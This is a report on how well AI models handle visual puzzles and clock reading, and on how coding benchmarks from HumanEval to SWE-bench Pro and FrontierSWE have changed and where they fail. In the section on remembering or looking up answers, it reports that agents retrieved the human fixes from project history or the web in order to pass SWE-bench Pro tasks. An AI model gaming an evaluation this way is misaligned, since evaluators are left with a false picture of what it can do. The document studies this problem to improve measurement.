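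GPT-5.5 did best among the six models, but it solved only nine of the 85 pictures (10.6%) and none on 11 of the 17 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 solved between two and seven each. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per picture. The high human scores suggest that the image generator seldom made the answers wrong when it redrew the layouts. With only 85 pictures, the models' ranking is unreliable, but the gap between them and people is far too large to be chance.

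The benchmark gives no credit for a near miss, such as counting 11 fields when there are 12, so the scores could hide partial skill, but many of the errors were large. On three tasks that required listing points or regions along a path, the models usually went wrong within the first two steps. On counting tasks, they missed a larger share of the objects when the picture contained more of them. When asked to find differences between two panels, some models answered "none" almost every time. Moving GPT-5.5 from its lowest reasoning effort to its highest raised its accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6% and multiplied the cost nearly a hundredfold.

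Zhang and colleagues then ran three of the models as coding agents, which could write and run their own image-analysis programs. Fable 5 improved from 3.5% to 50.6%, GPT-5.5 from 10.6% to 37.6%, and Opus 4.8 from 2.4% to 24.7%. Coding skill thus made up for some of the weakness in vision. Coding helped most when an agent could turn the puzzle into a measurement, for instance by cutting out a shape and comparing it with others. All three agents failed every picture that involved counting tangled loops.

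The agents also had trouble noticing when their programs had gone wrong. In a picture of a hedge maze, one agent's program mistook a shadowed hedge for a path and drew a route through it, and the agent inspected the drawing and accepted the route. Each picture took an agent 12 to 15 minutes and cost between $2.74 and $7.63.

These tests date from July 2026, before Astra. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) included Astra in a larger test that November. Its 2,876 questions covered skills such as counting, tracing lines, reading text and recognising mirror images, and a question was kept only if three reviewers had each answered it correctly within a minute. Astra solved 65.6%, Qwen 3.8-Max 63.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 37.2%. The scoring was generous, because a model passed a question if any of its three attempts was right.

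Astra's results varied greatly by skill. It solved 84% of the line-tracing questions, compared with 28% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although there were only 25 of them. On the 131 counting questions it scored 27.5%, the best of the eight models. That is far below the 82.7 it scored for counting in the study by Rasheed and colleagues, even with three attempts allowed. The counting tasks in the two tests differ greatly in difficulty. One of the questions that Su and colleagues published shows 106 rings of the same colour, which a person would have to count at nearly two per second to finish within the minute. "Easy for people" may be too strong a description of some of these questions.

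People also infer things that a picture doesn't show directly, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones or why someone has stopped chasing a bus. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 such questions about pictures and videos. Astra scored 53.6%, GPT-6.1 Sol 46.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 44.6%, against 93.1% for people. Without the pictures and videos, Astra scored 6.6%, so it could not have reached 53.6% by guessing from the wording.

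### Reading a clock

ClockBench, the clock test mentioned earlier, shows both fast progress and an odd kind of failure. It has 720 questions about 180 clock designs. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported the first results, from 2025, when the best model read 13.3% of the clocks correctly and people read 89.1%. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 50.6%, the figure that Stanford HAI reported.

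When people misread a clock, they were typically off by three minutes, but the models were typically off by one to three hours. Stanford HAI also reports that Fu and colleagues tried to fix this by training models on 5,000 computer-drawn clocks. The models got better at reading clocks in familiar styles, but not at reading photographs of real clocks or clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands.

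GPT-5.4's score is now several model generations old, and there is indirect evidence that newer models do better. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) trained an image generator to draw clocks showing a requested time, then used other models to check 960 of the drawings. GPT-5.6 Sol's reading matched the requested time in 71.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5's in 63.1% and a specialised clock reader's in 77.7%. A match normally requires both a correct drawing and a correct reading, so the models probably read these clocks more accurately than the figures suggest. However, all the requested times were quarter hours, so the figures aren't comparable with ClockBench's.

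### Why the models fail

One possible cause is that the model encodes the picture only once. A person who loses track of a rope can look again at the crossing, but the model has to work from the tokens it already has. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *KidVis* that cutting a picture into patches also breaks up continuous lines, so a model following one line jumps to another where they cross. They compared 20 models with three children aged six and seven on simple visual tasks. The children averaged 95.3 out of 100, and the best model, GPT-5, averaged 67.3. GPT-5's lowest score was 48.0, on tasks that involved following a path or sequence.

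Encoding the picture only once can't fully explain these failures. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can still shift its attention among the visual tokens as it reasons. Their coding agents could also crop, enlarge and re-examine the picture, yet even the best failed half the tasks. Astra's line-tracing score in the test by Su and colleagues is also evidence against the idea that dividing a picture into patches makes tracing impossible, unless Astra handles pictures in some new way.

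Another possible cause is that the models rely too much on what they learned from text. Su and colleagues showed several models a comic-style speech bubble containing the meaningless word "cirto". Three times, Astra read it as "Grito", Spanish for "shout" and the word such a bubble would normally contain. Wang and colleagues found that models shown a five-legged cat often counted four legs. Lengthy reasoning in words may make this worse. On an older ClockBench leaderboard, *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, GPT-5 Chat read 32.8% of the clocks correctly, but GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting read only 11.1%.

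More reasoning doesn't always hurt, since it improved Astra's results on several tasks in the study by Rasheed and colleagues. The two versions of GPT-5 may also differ in more than the amount of reasoning. The examples show that expectations sometimes override what is in the picture, but not how often. Of 8,573 wrong answers, Guo and colleagues attributed 53% to misperceiving something visible, 41% to failing to infer something hidden, and only 5% to faulty logic. Better understanding of the picture would help more than better logic, at least on their test.

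The gap between models and people may also look wider than it is because of how researchers choose their questions. Su and colleagues kept questions that all their reviewers got right, then removed those that models had already mastered. Any test built this way will show people ahead. The researchers don't say which models they used for the second step, which also makes it harder to compare models. If GPT-5.6 Sol was among them and Astra wasn't, removing the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol found easy would have lowered its score more than Astra's.

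The selection of hard examples doesn't fully explain these failures. Zhang and colleagues designed their tasks to be difficult for models, but a program generated the individual layouts, so the failures aren't limited to a few hand-picked images. Guo and colleagues dropped questions that were ambiguous, needed only perception or didn't get a unanimous answer from reviewers, and they don't list a model's success as a reason for dropping a question. People still led every model by almost 40 points. The weakness is real, but it is shrinking from one generation of models to the next. On the same test, Astra scored 53.6%, compared with 30.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%, compared with 23.5% for Opus 4.8.

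## How much better has software become at writing code since 2015?

The coding agents that attempted the ActiveVision puzzles made up for some of their weak vision by writing their own image-analysis programs. No software available in 2015 could have written such a program from a request in English. Progress since then is harder to follow than progress on ImageNet because no single test covers the whole period. As systems did well on one kind of programming task, researchers moved on to a larger one, from a few lines of code to a whole function, then to a contest problem, a repair in a real project, and now jobs that can take a system most of a day.

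### Programs of a few lines

In 2015, the automatic programmer on most office workers' computers was Flash Fill, a feature Microsoft had added to Excel in 2013. A user with a column of full names types "A. Lovelace" beside "Ada Lovelace", and Flash Fill completes the column. It works out which programs, in a small language for cutting and joining text, would turn the full name into the shortened one. One candidate copies the first letter of the name, and another always writes the letter A. Flash Fill runs the candidate it ranks highest, and if the user gives a second example, it rules out any candidates that don't fit. The language can only rearrange text, so Flash Fill can't write any other kind of program.

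DeepCoder, which researchers at Microsoft and the University of Cambridge built in 2016, added a neural network to this kind of search. It worked from five examples of an input and the desired output, usually lists of numbers, and couldn't take a description in words. It had to find a program of up to five lines that fitted all the examples. One such program keeps the negative numbers in a list, multiplies them by four, sorts them and reverses the order. The network used the examples to estimate how likely each of a few dozen permitted operations was to appear in the answer. An ordinary search then tried combinations of the most likely operations first, which made the search roughly ten times faster.

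Working programmers used autocompletion, which suggests the next word or two of code as they type. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) traces it from Microsoft's IntelliSense, which in 1996 looked up the names that could validly come next, to Tabnine, which from about 2018 used statistics on which words tend to follow others in public code. It reports that before today's language models, such tools could finish a phrase or find existing code but could not write several lines of new logic.

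### One function at a time

OpenAI's Codex passed that limit in 2021. According to Michels and colleagues, OpenAI built it by further training GPT-3, its general language model, on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. To measure the result, OpenAI wrote HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 small problems. Each gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, such as checking whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The model writes the rest, and its answer counts only if it passes all of a set of hidden tests.

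Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-3 without the extra training solved none. Codex picks each token partly at random, so the same request produces different programs. With 100 attempts at each problem, at least one was right for about 70% of the problems. The probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes the tests is called pass@*k*.

The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to make five attempts and see whether any succeeds, but the result for each problem would depend heavily on luck. OpenAI instead made a larger number of attempts, *n*, counted the *c* that passed, and computed

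pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

for each problem, then averaged over the problems. C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no success.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 pass. The attempts can form C(10, 5) = 252 different groups of five, of which C(7, 5) = 21 contain only failures. The pass@5 estimate is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. If fewer than five attempts had failed, every group would contain a success and the estimate would be 100%.

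The formula above is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many repetitions, because any five of the ten attempts are as fair a sample as five new ones. A simpler method is to assume that the model succeeds 30% of the time, so that five attempts all fail with probability 0.7⁵ and pass@5 is about 83%. On average, this method gives too low a figure. The 30% is itself an estimate, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and because raising to the fifth power isn't linear, the resulting errors don't cancel.

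A high pass@100 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the hundred programs works. For a programmer who has no tests ready, pass@1 better reflects what using the model is like. Anthropic reported a HumanEval pass@1 of 93.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. Michels and colleagues describe the early coding benchmarks as saturated, so HumanEval scores are now mainly of historical interest.

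### Contest problems

HumanEval's problem descriptions nearly state the method. Programming contest problems are puzzles several paragraphs long, and contestants have to invent a method and write a program that gives the right answers on hidden inputs and runs within a time limit.

In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode attempted such problems by generating up to a million programs for each one and discarding those that failed the problem's sample tests, about 99% of them. It ran the remaining programs on further inputs and grouped together those that gave the same outputs, since they were probably versions of the same solution. It then submitted one program from each of the largest groups, up to ten in all. Pass@*k* leaves out this selection step. In ten contests on the website Codeforces, AlphaCode's average position was within the top 54.3%, about the middle of the field.

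Three years later, OpenAI and Google entered systems in a separate AI track at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where university teams of three have five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI reported that its models solved all 12, 11 of them on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth. Google reported that a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten. The best student team solved 11. The systems had the same amount of time as the students but may have cost far more to run, and neither company gave the computing cost in its announcement. Both results were reported by the developers themselves and come from a single contest. Still, the improvement from the middle of an online field to the top of a world final is too large to be explained by one favorable set of problems.

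### Repairing a real project

A contest program starts from scratch and nobody has to maintain it, but much professional programming consists of changing code that other people wrote. In 2023, researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago built SWE-bench to test how well AI systems do this. They collected 2,294 cases from 12 public Python projects in which someone had reported a problem and a programmer had fixed it. The system receives the report and the project's files as they stood before the fix, and has to solve the problem itself. Claude 2, the best of the models first tested, solved 1.96% of the cases.

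The following year OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 cases. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers helped check the cases, and three reviewed each one to confirm that the issue was clear and the tests were fair.

One case comes from Astropy, a library that astronomers use for calculations. Astropy lets them combine simple mathematical models into larger ones, and one of its functions returns a grid of true and false values showing which inputs affect which outputs. According to the issue, this grid is right for a pair of independent straight lines, but when the pair is part of a larger combination, the grid wrongly shows the two lines as depending on each other.

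A coding agent's attempt at this case might go as follows:

1. The harness gives the model the issue, the location of the repository and a list of tools. In Epoch AI's setup, these include a command line for running programs and an editor for viewing and changing files.
2. The model writes a command that searches the repository for the function named in the issue. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model is working from. The search leads to a file called `separable.py`.
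3. The agent writes a short script that reproduces the example in the issue, and runs it. The wrong grid appears, which confirms the fault.
4. The agent opens the file and finds the code that joins two grids. For the left-hand grid, the code copies the existing values. For the right-hand one, it fills the whole area with 1s, which mean "true", and so erases the information that the two lines are independent.
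5. The agent replaces the `1` with `right`, the name of the grid that the code should have copied.
6. The agent runs its script again and gets the correct grid. It then runs the project's existing tests to check that the change hasn't broken anything else, and submits the repair.

The evaluators then run tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair, and others passed before and must still pass. Epoch AI tells the agent not to change the tests. The evaluators also cut off internet access and delete the project's later history so the agent can't look up the human programmer's fix.

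Codex had to write a HumanEval function in one go without running it, whereas an agent can test a guess and try again. This loop is expensive because the model processes the whole conversation again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens over a 50-step repair, although the final conversation has only 50,000. Harnesses can lower the price by storing and reusing much of this earlier work.

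### Larger jobs

The Astropy repair changes one line. The average fix in the original SWE-bench changes about 33 lines in fewer than two files. SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in September 2025, keeps the format, but its repairs are larger, averaging 107 lines in about four files. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the benchmark's public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, whereas SWE-bench Verified uses only Python.

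The next table gives the scores of models tested on both Verified and Pro, plus the best early result on Verified. Scale AI measured GPT-5's score on Pro, and the other figures are the developers' own. Opus 4.5's score on Verified comes from ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. Fable 5's score on Pro comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, and its score on Verified comes from Agentpedia, a blog that reproduces Anthropic's figures.

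| Model | Released | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 33.2% | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 74.9% | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 80.9% | 51.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 95.0% | 80.3% |

The failure rate on Verified fell by about three-quarters in seven months, from 19.1% with Opus 4.5 to 5.0% with Fable 5. That leaves little room for improvement. Epoch AI had estimated that 5–10% of the cases contain errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

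The harness may account for much of the 28-point jump on Pro from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5. CAIS found that GPT-5's score differed by about 25 points between a bare command line and Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness (not the 2021 model called Codex). The later rise to 80.3% is harder to explain this way. CAIS got 51.4% when it ran Opus 4.5 in a plain harness, almost exactly Anthropic's figure, so at least the starting point for that rise is sound.

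Terminal-Bench, which researchers at Stanford and the Laude Institute launched in 2025, covers more than repairs. It gives an agent a command line and a job, such as building a program from its source code or setting up a server, and a script then checks the final state of the machine. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 scored 43.2% on the first version.

The jobs in FrontierSWE are larger still. In posts republished by Backlist, the benchmark's developer, Proximal, said Fable 5 worked productively on many of them for close to 20 hours. Proximal also said Fable 5 had saturated individual tasks, which suggests each job has a graded score rather than a pass or fail.

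Version 2 of FrontierSWE provides the clearest comparison of recent models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists coding among the main areas of improvement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the new model scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, compared with 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 62.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 56.3% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 thus scored almost 14 points higher than Fable 5.1, the model it replaced. Anthropic chose which tests to publish, and it ran each model on FrontierSWE v2 at the highest effort available. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 built a working prototype operating system in eight days, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

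GPT-6.2 Astra isn't in that table because it came out eight days later. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better coding and a cleaner code style. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Sol, its cheaper model, came within half a percentage point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of production-quality code, at about a fifth of the cost per task. That result doesn't show how either model compares with Fable 5.2 at coding.

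When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October, it claimed that the model led in nearly all the categories compared, which included coding, and beat Opus 5.5 and other models on several benchmarks, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*. In Anthropic's table, Carbon scores one point below Opus 5.5 on FrontierSWE v2. Both companies may be reporting accurately, since each can choose tests on which its own models do well.

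Google's cheaper models have also improved. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a fast everyday model from November, scored 57% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, according to Google's figures reported by TecAdmin (2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash, from the line that Hydrogen replaces, scored 18.2% on the same version of the benchmark.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) provides an independent comparison, though it dates from September. The company combines several tests into a Coding Agent Index and runs models in their developers' own harnesses. Fable 5.1 led with 70, and GPT-6 Astra scored 67. Astra scored only two points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but used about a third as many tokens, so Astra improved efficiency more than skill on these tests.

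### Why the scores don't form one curve

The best first score fell from 28.8% for Codex in 2021 to 1.96% for Claude 2 in 2023 because the tasks had become much harder, not because software had become worse at programming. The same thing happens even within Terminal-Bench, whose tasks have been replaced several times. In the next table, Opus 5's score comes from *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on that model's release. GPT-5.2-Codex's score comes from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025), and GPT-6 Astra's comes from InfoQ (2026).

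| Version | Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 43.2% |
| 2.0 | GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 64% |
| 2.1 | Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 88.0% |
| 3.0 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 43.5% |
| 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.9% |

Opus 4 and Opus 5 have almost the same score, fourteen months apart, but they were tested on different tasks, so the scores don't imply that Anthropic's models made no progress in between.

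Scores can also be hard to compare even when the tasks are identical. CAIS ran GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro in a bare command line and got 50.5%. The same model scored 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex CLI, and OpenAI reported 57.7%. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the three figures were 38.3%, 50.7% and 54.4%. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly for models that hadn't changed. A chart that mixes harnesses may therefore present better engineering around the model as progress in the model. The distinction hardly matters to someone buying a coding agent, since they get both, but it matters for judging what the training achieved.

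The number of attempts also differs. HumanEval's headline figure is based on one attempt per problem, AlphaCode was allowed ten submissions, and OpenAI's ICPC entry needed nine on its hardest problem.

Even the order of the models depends on the test. Fable 5.1 is three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index but nine points behind it in Anthropic's own table for FrontierSWE v2. If both tests measured the same skill, the reversal would have to come from harnesses, effort settings or chance. It is at least as likely that the tests call for somewhat different skills.

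Analysts can link two benchmarks if they have tested many models on both under the same conditions, but this was impossible in the early years. DeepCoder couldn't attempt HumanEval because it couldn't process written descriptions, and Codex couldn't search a repository or run its tests.

For that reason, the growth in the size of the tasks is better evidence of a large change than any of the percentages. An agent that repairs a repository has to write or change functions, as Codex did, but it also has to find the code that needs changing, diagnose the fault and avoid breaking the rest. A system that does this reliably can do more than one that fills in a function, regardless of how each scored on its own test.

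Size is only a rough guide to difficulty, however. The Astropy repair changed one line, and most of the work was finding that line, while a 50-line contest answer may depend on a mathematical insight. From HumanEval to SWE-bench Pro, someone had also already decided what the software should do and written tests to check the answers, which makes even the larger tasks easier than much of a programmer's job.

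## How much of the rise in coding scores reflects better programming?

Most of these scores rely on tests that programmers wrote to check their own fixes. The benchmarks' builders later used the same tests to grade models, which might fix the bug another way. Such tests can fail a correct fix or pass an incomplete one. The model may also have the human fix in its training data or find it during the test. Even a fix that passes may be code that the project's maintainers would reject.

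### Faulty tests

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had released 18 months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 cases, the ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each case. In 82 of the 138 cases (59.4%), they found faults in the tests or description that made the case extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for a very capable model or person.

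In 35.5% of the audited cases, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. For example, one issue concerns a diagram tool that ignores Python's type labels. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the issue didn't mention. In one case, a programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once, but the models received a report of only one and were tested on all three.

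Faults like these push scores down. The 82 cases make up 16% of the benchmark, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the benchmark's cases. OpenAI's figure is based on more cases than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%, which Brand and Denain (2025) made in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* by inspecting 40 of the 85 cases that five leading systems had all failed.

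OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. After coding agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

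Some faults in SWE-bench Pro raise scores, because tests that check too little of the requested feature let an incomplete solution pass. This was the fault the engineers named most often in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the one the agents named most often in 4.1%. Subtracting these from the faulty tasks leaves 23–25% of the benchmark, where the faults would mostly make a correct solution fail. That is near the top of the range in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong that audits the whole set and finds 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

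A fixed number of impossible tasks makes the rise in scores look smaller and can't cause it, because every model fails those tasks. If a quarter of the tasks are impossible, a rise from 30% to 60% overall is a rise from 40% to 80% on the solvable tasks.

### Remembering the answer or looking it up

If no model could pass the over-strict cases fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84% on SWE-bench Verified and 75% on SWE-bench Pro. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% and 80.3%. It failed only about 25 cases on Verified, so it passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers faulted. A model might guess some of the missing details from a project's conventions, or it might remember them from training.

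OpenAI found signs of memory in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 cases that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning roughly identified the software release that had introduced it. Thirty-one cases account for 6.2 points on a 500-case test. Memory could also raise scores on sound cases, where a correct answer doesn't show whether the model remembered the solution or worked it out.

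OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each case for 15 turns. GPT-5 had the answers and tried different ways of getting the models to reproduce them, and a second model checked the strongest results to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of some cases. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced a fix from the case's identification number alone.

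OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvement in programming. The evidence doesn't establish this, because OpenAI published examples of remembered cases but didn't count how many each model remembered or measure how much this raised its score.

Scale AI tried to prevent contamination when it built SWE-bench Pro. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the public tasks come from projects with licences such as the GPL, whose legal conditions on reuse discourage companies from training on the code. This seems to have helped. OpenAI found fewer and milder examples of contamination when it checked SWE-bench Pro, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

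But an agent that hasn't memorized a fix may still be able to look it up. According to Hyrax (2026), researchers at the coding-tool company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project's stored history or the web in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions this way.

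Opus 4.8 lost 14 points, much less than the 63% might suggest. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of its original score, so it apparently still solved about three-quarters of those tasks when it had to work out the answer. Cursor sells a competing model, and Hyrax's account is second-hand, but Cursor's own model lost a similar amount.

### Would the project accept the code?

In most shared projects, a programmer submits a change, called a patch, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the project's code. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported how maintainers judged patches that models had written for SWE-bench Verified.

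METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues, and about nine in ten of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR didn't tell the reviewers whether a person or a model had written a patch.

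Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR also asked them to review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%.

Even with this adjustment, the models scored 24.2 points lower (standard error 2.7) when maintainers judged their patches than when automatic tests did. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported fault.

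The comparison disadvantages the models because they had a single attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models are incapable of satisfying a maintainer. The comparison also favors the models in one way, because METR asked the reviewers to overlook missing tests, although maintainers would normally expect a patch to include them.

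The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the automatic tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one of the issues. This finding and OpenAI's can both be true, because OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct patch, and a model's patch may be wrong even when the tests are unfair. OpenAI had also selected the cases its model found hardest.

Whether the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance grew matters more for judging the rise in scores. METR found that adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. The test score rose about 28 points a year, from 30 of 95 issues passed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 63 with Sonnet 4.5. Acceptance therefore rose about 18 points a year, so about two-thirds of the rise in test scores carried over to code that maintainers would merge. The standard error on the difference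 is 5.5 points a year, so the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to all of the rise.

The trend also depends on which models and projects METR includes. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, the gap narrowed. METR calls the evidence on the trend weak. The gap can also widen without newer models writing worse code. If maintainers always accepted half of the passing patches, doubling the test score would double both the acceptance rate and the gap.

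Ordinary tests can miss security faults too. TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* describes a study of 18 models by Veracode, a company that sells code scanning. The models' code worked almost every time, but 38% of it contained vulnerabilities, down from 44%. That was the first significant improvement in over a year of Veracode's reports. Most of the improvement was in avoiding cross-site scripting, a flaw that models can learn to avoid by recognising a pattern. They still did poorly where avoiding a flaw requires following data through several functions.

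### Training for the benchmark

A developer can raise a benchmark score by training a model on tasks like those in the benchmark. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such training transfers to other programming tasks. It examines seven models that other groups had trained on records of agents resolving issues like those in SWE-bench. The models started from open Qwen models with 7 or 32 billion weights, and the training had raised their scores on SWE-bench Verified by 13 to 33 points.

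The researchers gave the models three other kinds of task based on Django, the web framework that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified's cases. The models had to write a function from its description, finish a half-written function, or repair a broken one. A fourth test used contest-style problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. Across the 28 comparisons with the original models, scores fell in 18 and rose in ten. Six of the ten rises were in writing functions, and none was larger than five points. One model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, rose from 7.0% to 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified but fell from 47.4% to 40.1% at repairing Django functions.

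The gains on SWE-bench are still informative, because resolving an issue requires a model to search files, use tools and act on the results over many steps. The Django tests gave the models one attempt and no tools, so they couldn't measure improvement in those skills. The two models with the largest losses were also the ones that sometimes failed to follow the required answer format.

The experiment also covers only small, open models. Developers of the largest models usually report gains on many benchmarks at once, including some unrelated to coding, and Shibaev and colleagues accept this as stronger evidence of real improvement. But they found that a model can gain 30 points on SWE-bench without getting better at closely related tasks. A higher SWE-bench score alone is therefore poor evidence of better programming in general.

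### Small tasks and better harnesses

SWE-bench Verified covers only a small part of a programmer's work. According to Brand and Denain, its reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need under 15 minutes for 39% of the issues and between 15 minutes and an hour for 52%. They expected only three issues to take more than four hours. These estimates may be too low, because when METR had engineers fix four of the issues rated under 15 minutes, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. About 87% of the issues are bug fixes, and more than 80% of the issues come from five projects. A model that scores 95% therefore succeeds at nearly all of these small, clearly described repairs in well-known Python projects.

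Harnesses affect scores on this benchmark as well as on SWE-bench Pro. Brand and Denain report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% in one harness and 70.2% in another. GPT-4o scored 23% in the SWE-Agent harness and 33.2% in the Agentless harness. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% in Epoch AI's harness, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. Some models often couldn't use the tools in Epoch AI's harness, and each such failure counted as a failed case.

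Better harnesses can't explain the whole rise, though. The five models in METR's study all used the same harness, and the share of issues they passed still doubled in about 15 months. Part of that gain may have come from the models learning to use the harness's tools, which is a skill for an agent but narrower than programming.

Developers have also scored models on slightly different sets of cases. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's score covers 477 cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's covers 489. Epoch AI itself leaves out 16 cases that don't run reliably on its machines, and it expects the omission to make almost no difference to its results.

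### Tests built to avoid these faults

Newer benchmarks address several of these objections. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that assesses whether a maintainer would merge a model's code. It comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers built the tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and wrote criteria for accepting or rejecting a patch. Cognition keeps the tasks private to limit contamination.

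The agent receives a short description of the job and the project's general rules for contributors. After it submits a patch, the grading works as follows:

1. Software tests whether the patch does what the description asked for. In complex tasks, a language model can first adapt the tests to a solution that uses different names or wording.
2. The project's own checks look for build failures, style errors and damage to existing features.
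3. The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original, unrepaired code. They should fail there, because a test that passes on the faulty code doesn't detect the fault.
4. Other checks establish whether the patch changes more files or lines than it needs to.
5. A language model compares the quality of the code with the maintainer's written criteria.

Maintainers mark a criterion as a blocker if they would refuse any patch that failed it. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero. A patch that passes every blocker gets the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, so one that misses minor criteria worth 20% of the total scores 80%.

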